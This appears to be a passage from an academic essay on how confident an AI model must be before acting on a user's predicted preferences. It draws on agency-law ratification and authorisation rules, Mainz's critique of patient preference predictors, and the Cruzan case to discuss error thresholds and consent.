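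Approval after the fact matters a good deal in both systems. American law calls it ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had acted with authority. Ratification is a sensible way for two people to settle who pays, but later approval is much less useful for testing whether an assistant predicts well, since people often accept choices they would not have made.

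### Predicting which errors a person would accept

When a user has not set a threshold, a system could predict the one she would choose. But that prediction can also be wrong, so she might care how sure the system has to be before relying on it. Predicting her answer to that question raises the same question again, and so on.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, raises this problem for hospitals. The paper responds to *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, 2022), which defends predictors against earlier objections. Patients have preferences about treatment and also about how others work out which treatment they want. Mainz calls the latter second-order preferences, and argues that nobody has shown in principle why preferences about treatment should take priority over them.

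In Mainz's main example, Adam has not spoken to his mother for years and strongly believes she should have no say in his care. After a severe brain haemorrhage, he would prefer to come off life support, but he has never told anyone this. His mother guesses his preference correctly, but all his other relatives guess wrongly. If doctors exclude his mother, as he wanted, he stays on life support, which he would not want. A predictor might identify the right treatment, but Adam could have objected to its use too. Mainz cites a survey in which about 15% of patients did not want a predictor used, close to the 15.2% in the later survey by Refolo and colleagues.

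According to Mainz, Jardas and colleagues justify using predictors by default with a study in which most patients cared more about getting the right treatment than about how others chose it. Mainz replies that a particular patient may not share the majority's priorities, and that predicting whether she objects to predictors may matter as much as predicting which treatment she wants. But the best way to find out whether she objects might be to use the predictor, which is what she may object to.

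Mainz concedes that people probably care less about each further level of preference, and that the objection also applies to relatives, since they too predict what the patient would want. He also concedes that the alternative, in which doctors do what they think is best for the patient without considering her preferences, respects her autonomy even less. He concludes that hospitals should go on developing predictors but look for better ways to take second-order preferences into account.

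The regress often makes no difference to what the system should do. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a user would choose a threshold of 0.80 and thinks she would otherwise choose 0.99. This uncertainty matters only when the assistant's confidence that she would endorse an action falls between the two thresholds, as with a user who can compare the two losses only roughly.

A decision theorist might handle the remaining cases by averaging the possible losses. Suppose a missed endorsement always has a loss of 5. A false attribution then has a loss of 20 if her threshold is 0.80 and 495 if it is 0.99. The average is 115, which gives a threshold of 0.96. If instead a false attribution always has a loss of 20, and a cautious user just minds clutter less, the average loss from a missed endorsement is about 4.04 and the threshold is 0.83. Both calculations use the same two thresholds and the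 same 80% confidence, but they rest on different meanings of caution. Somebody has to choose between those meanings before doing the arithmetic, so Rudner's point applies here too.

### Whether one authorisation is enough

Suppose the user tells her assistant to delete anything it is 90% sure she doesn't need. It no longer has to predict her threshold, because she has set it. It may still misjudge what her instruction covers, but so might a human assistant, and nobody thinks a person who gives an instruction must also authorise each interpretation of it. The assistant therefore needs no further permission, although some uncertainty remains.

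The user needs to know what she is agreeing to. The Restatement offers a useful model in its rules on when a principal can consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, such as an agent using her property for its own purposes. The agent must tell her the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement, and her consent must concern a specific act or a type of act she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An assistant that makes 20 deletions a day with a 90% threshold could get as many as two a day wrong, and she should hear that before she agrees. A clause allowing "actions we consider helpful" would meet neither requirement.

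Under the Restatement, an authorisation also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Prediction can help the agent notice that she may have changed her mind. For example, if she starts restoring folders that the assistant deleted, the assistant should stop and ask, even though she has not withdrawn the instruction.

An ordinary authorisation from S would not have lasted either, because an agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to decide, unless a written document provides otherwise. Howard and colleagues suggest that advance directives could record how a patient wants others to make decisions for her, including whether they should use a predictor. Such a directive could also state which mistake she fears more. A healthy 26-year-old would probably find that easier to answer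 than whether she would want a feeding tube in each of a dozen possible conditions.

### People who never gave one

If a user is able to answer, the assistant should ask her once about each broad kind of act. Until she replies, it should take only the steps her requests clearly require and make only changes she can easily undo. If a developer chooses a bolder default because 85% of users accept it, the other 15% get a policy they reject, based on evidence about other people. That is tolerable if they can easily change the setting and reverse what the assistant has done, but not if the default lets the assistant delete the only copies of their files.

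S never gave an authorisation, and nobody can ask her for one. A court or legislature could set the threshold for all such patients, as Missouri did when it required clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's wishes. A public rule treats patients alike, and people can argue about it before it affects them. But it imposes one weighting of the two mistakes on everybody, including patients who would have dreaded years of unwanted treatment more than an early death.

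If her relatives set the threshold instead, they should agree on it before they see the prediction. Otherwise her husband could decide that 80% is enough because the predictor gave 80%, and her parents could ask for 95% for the same reason.
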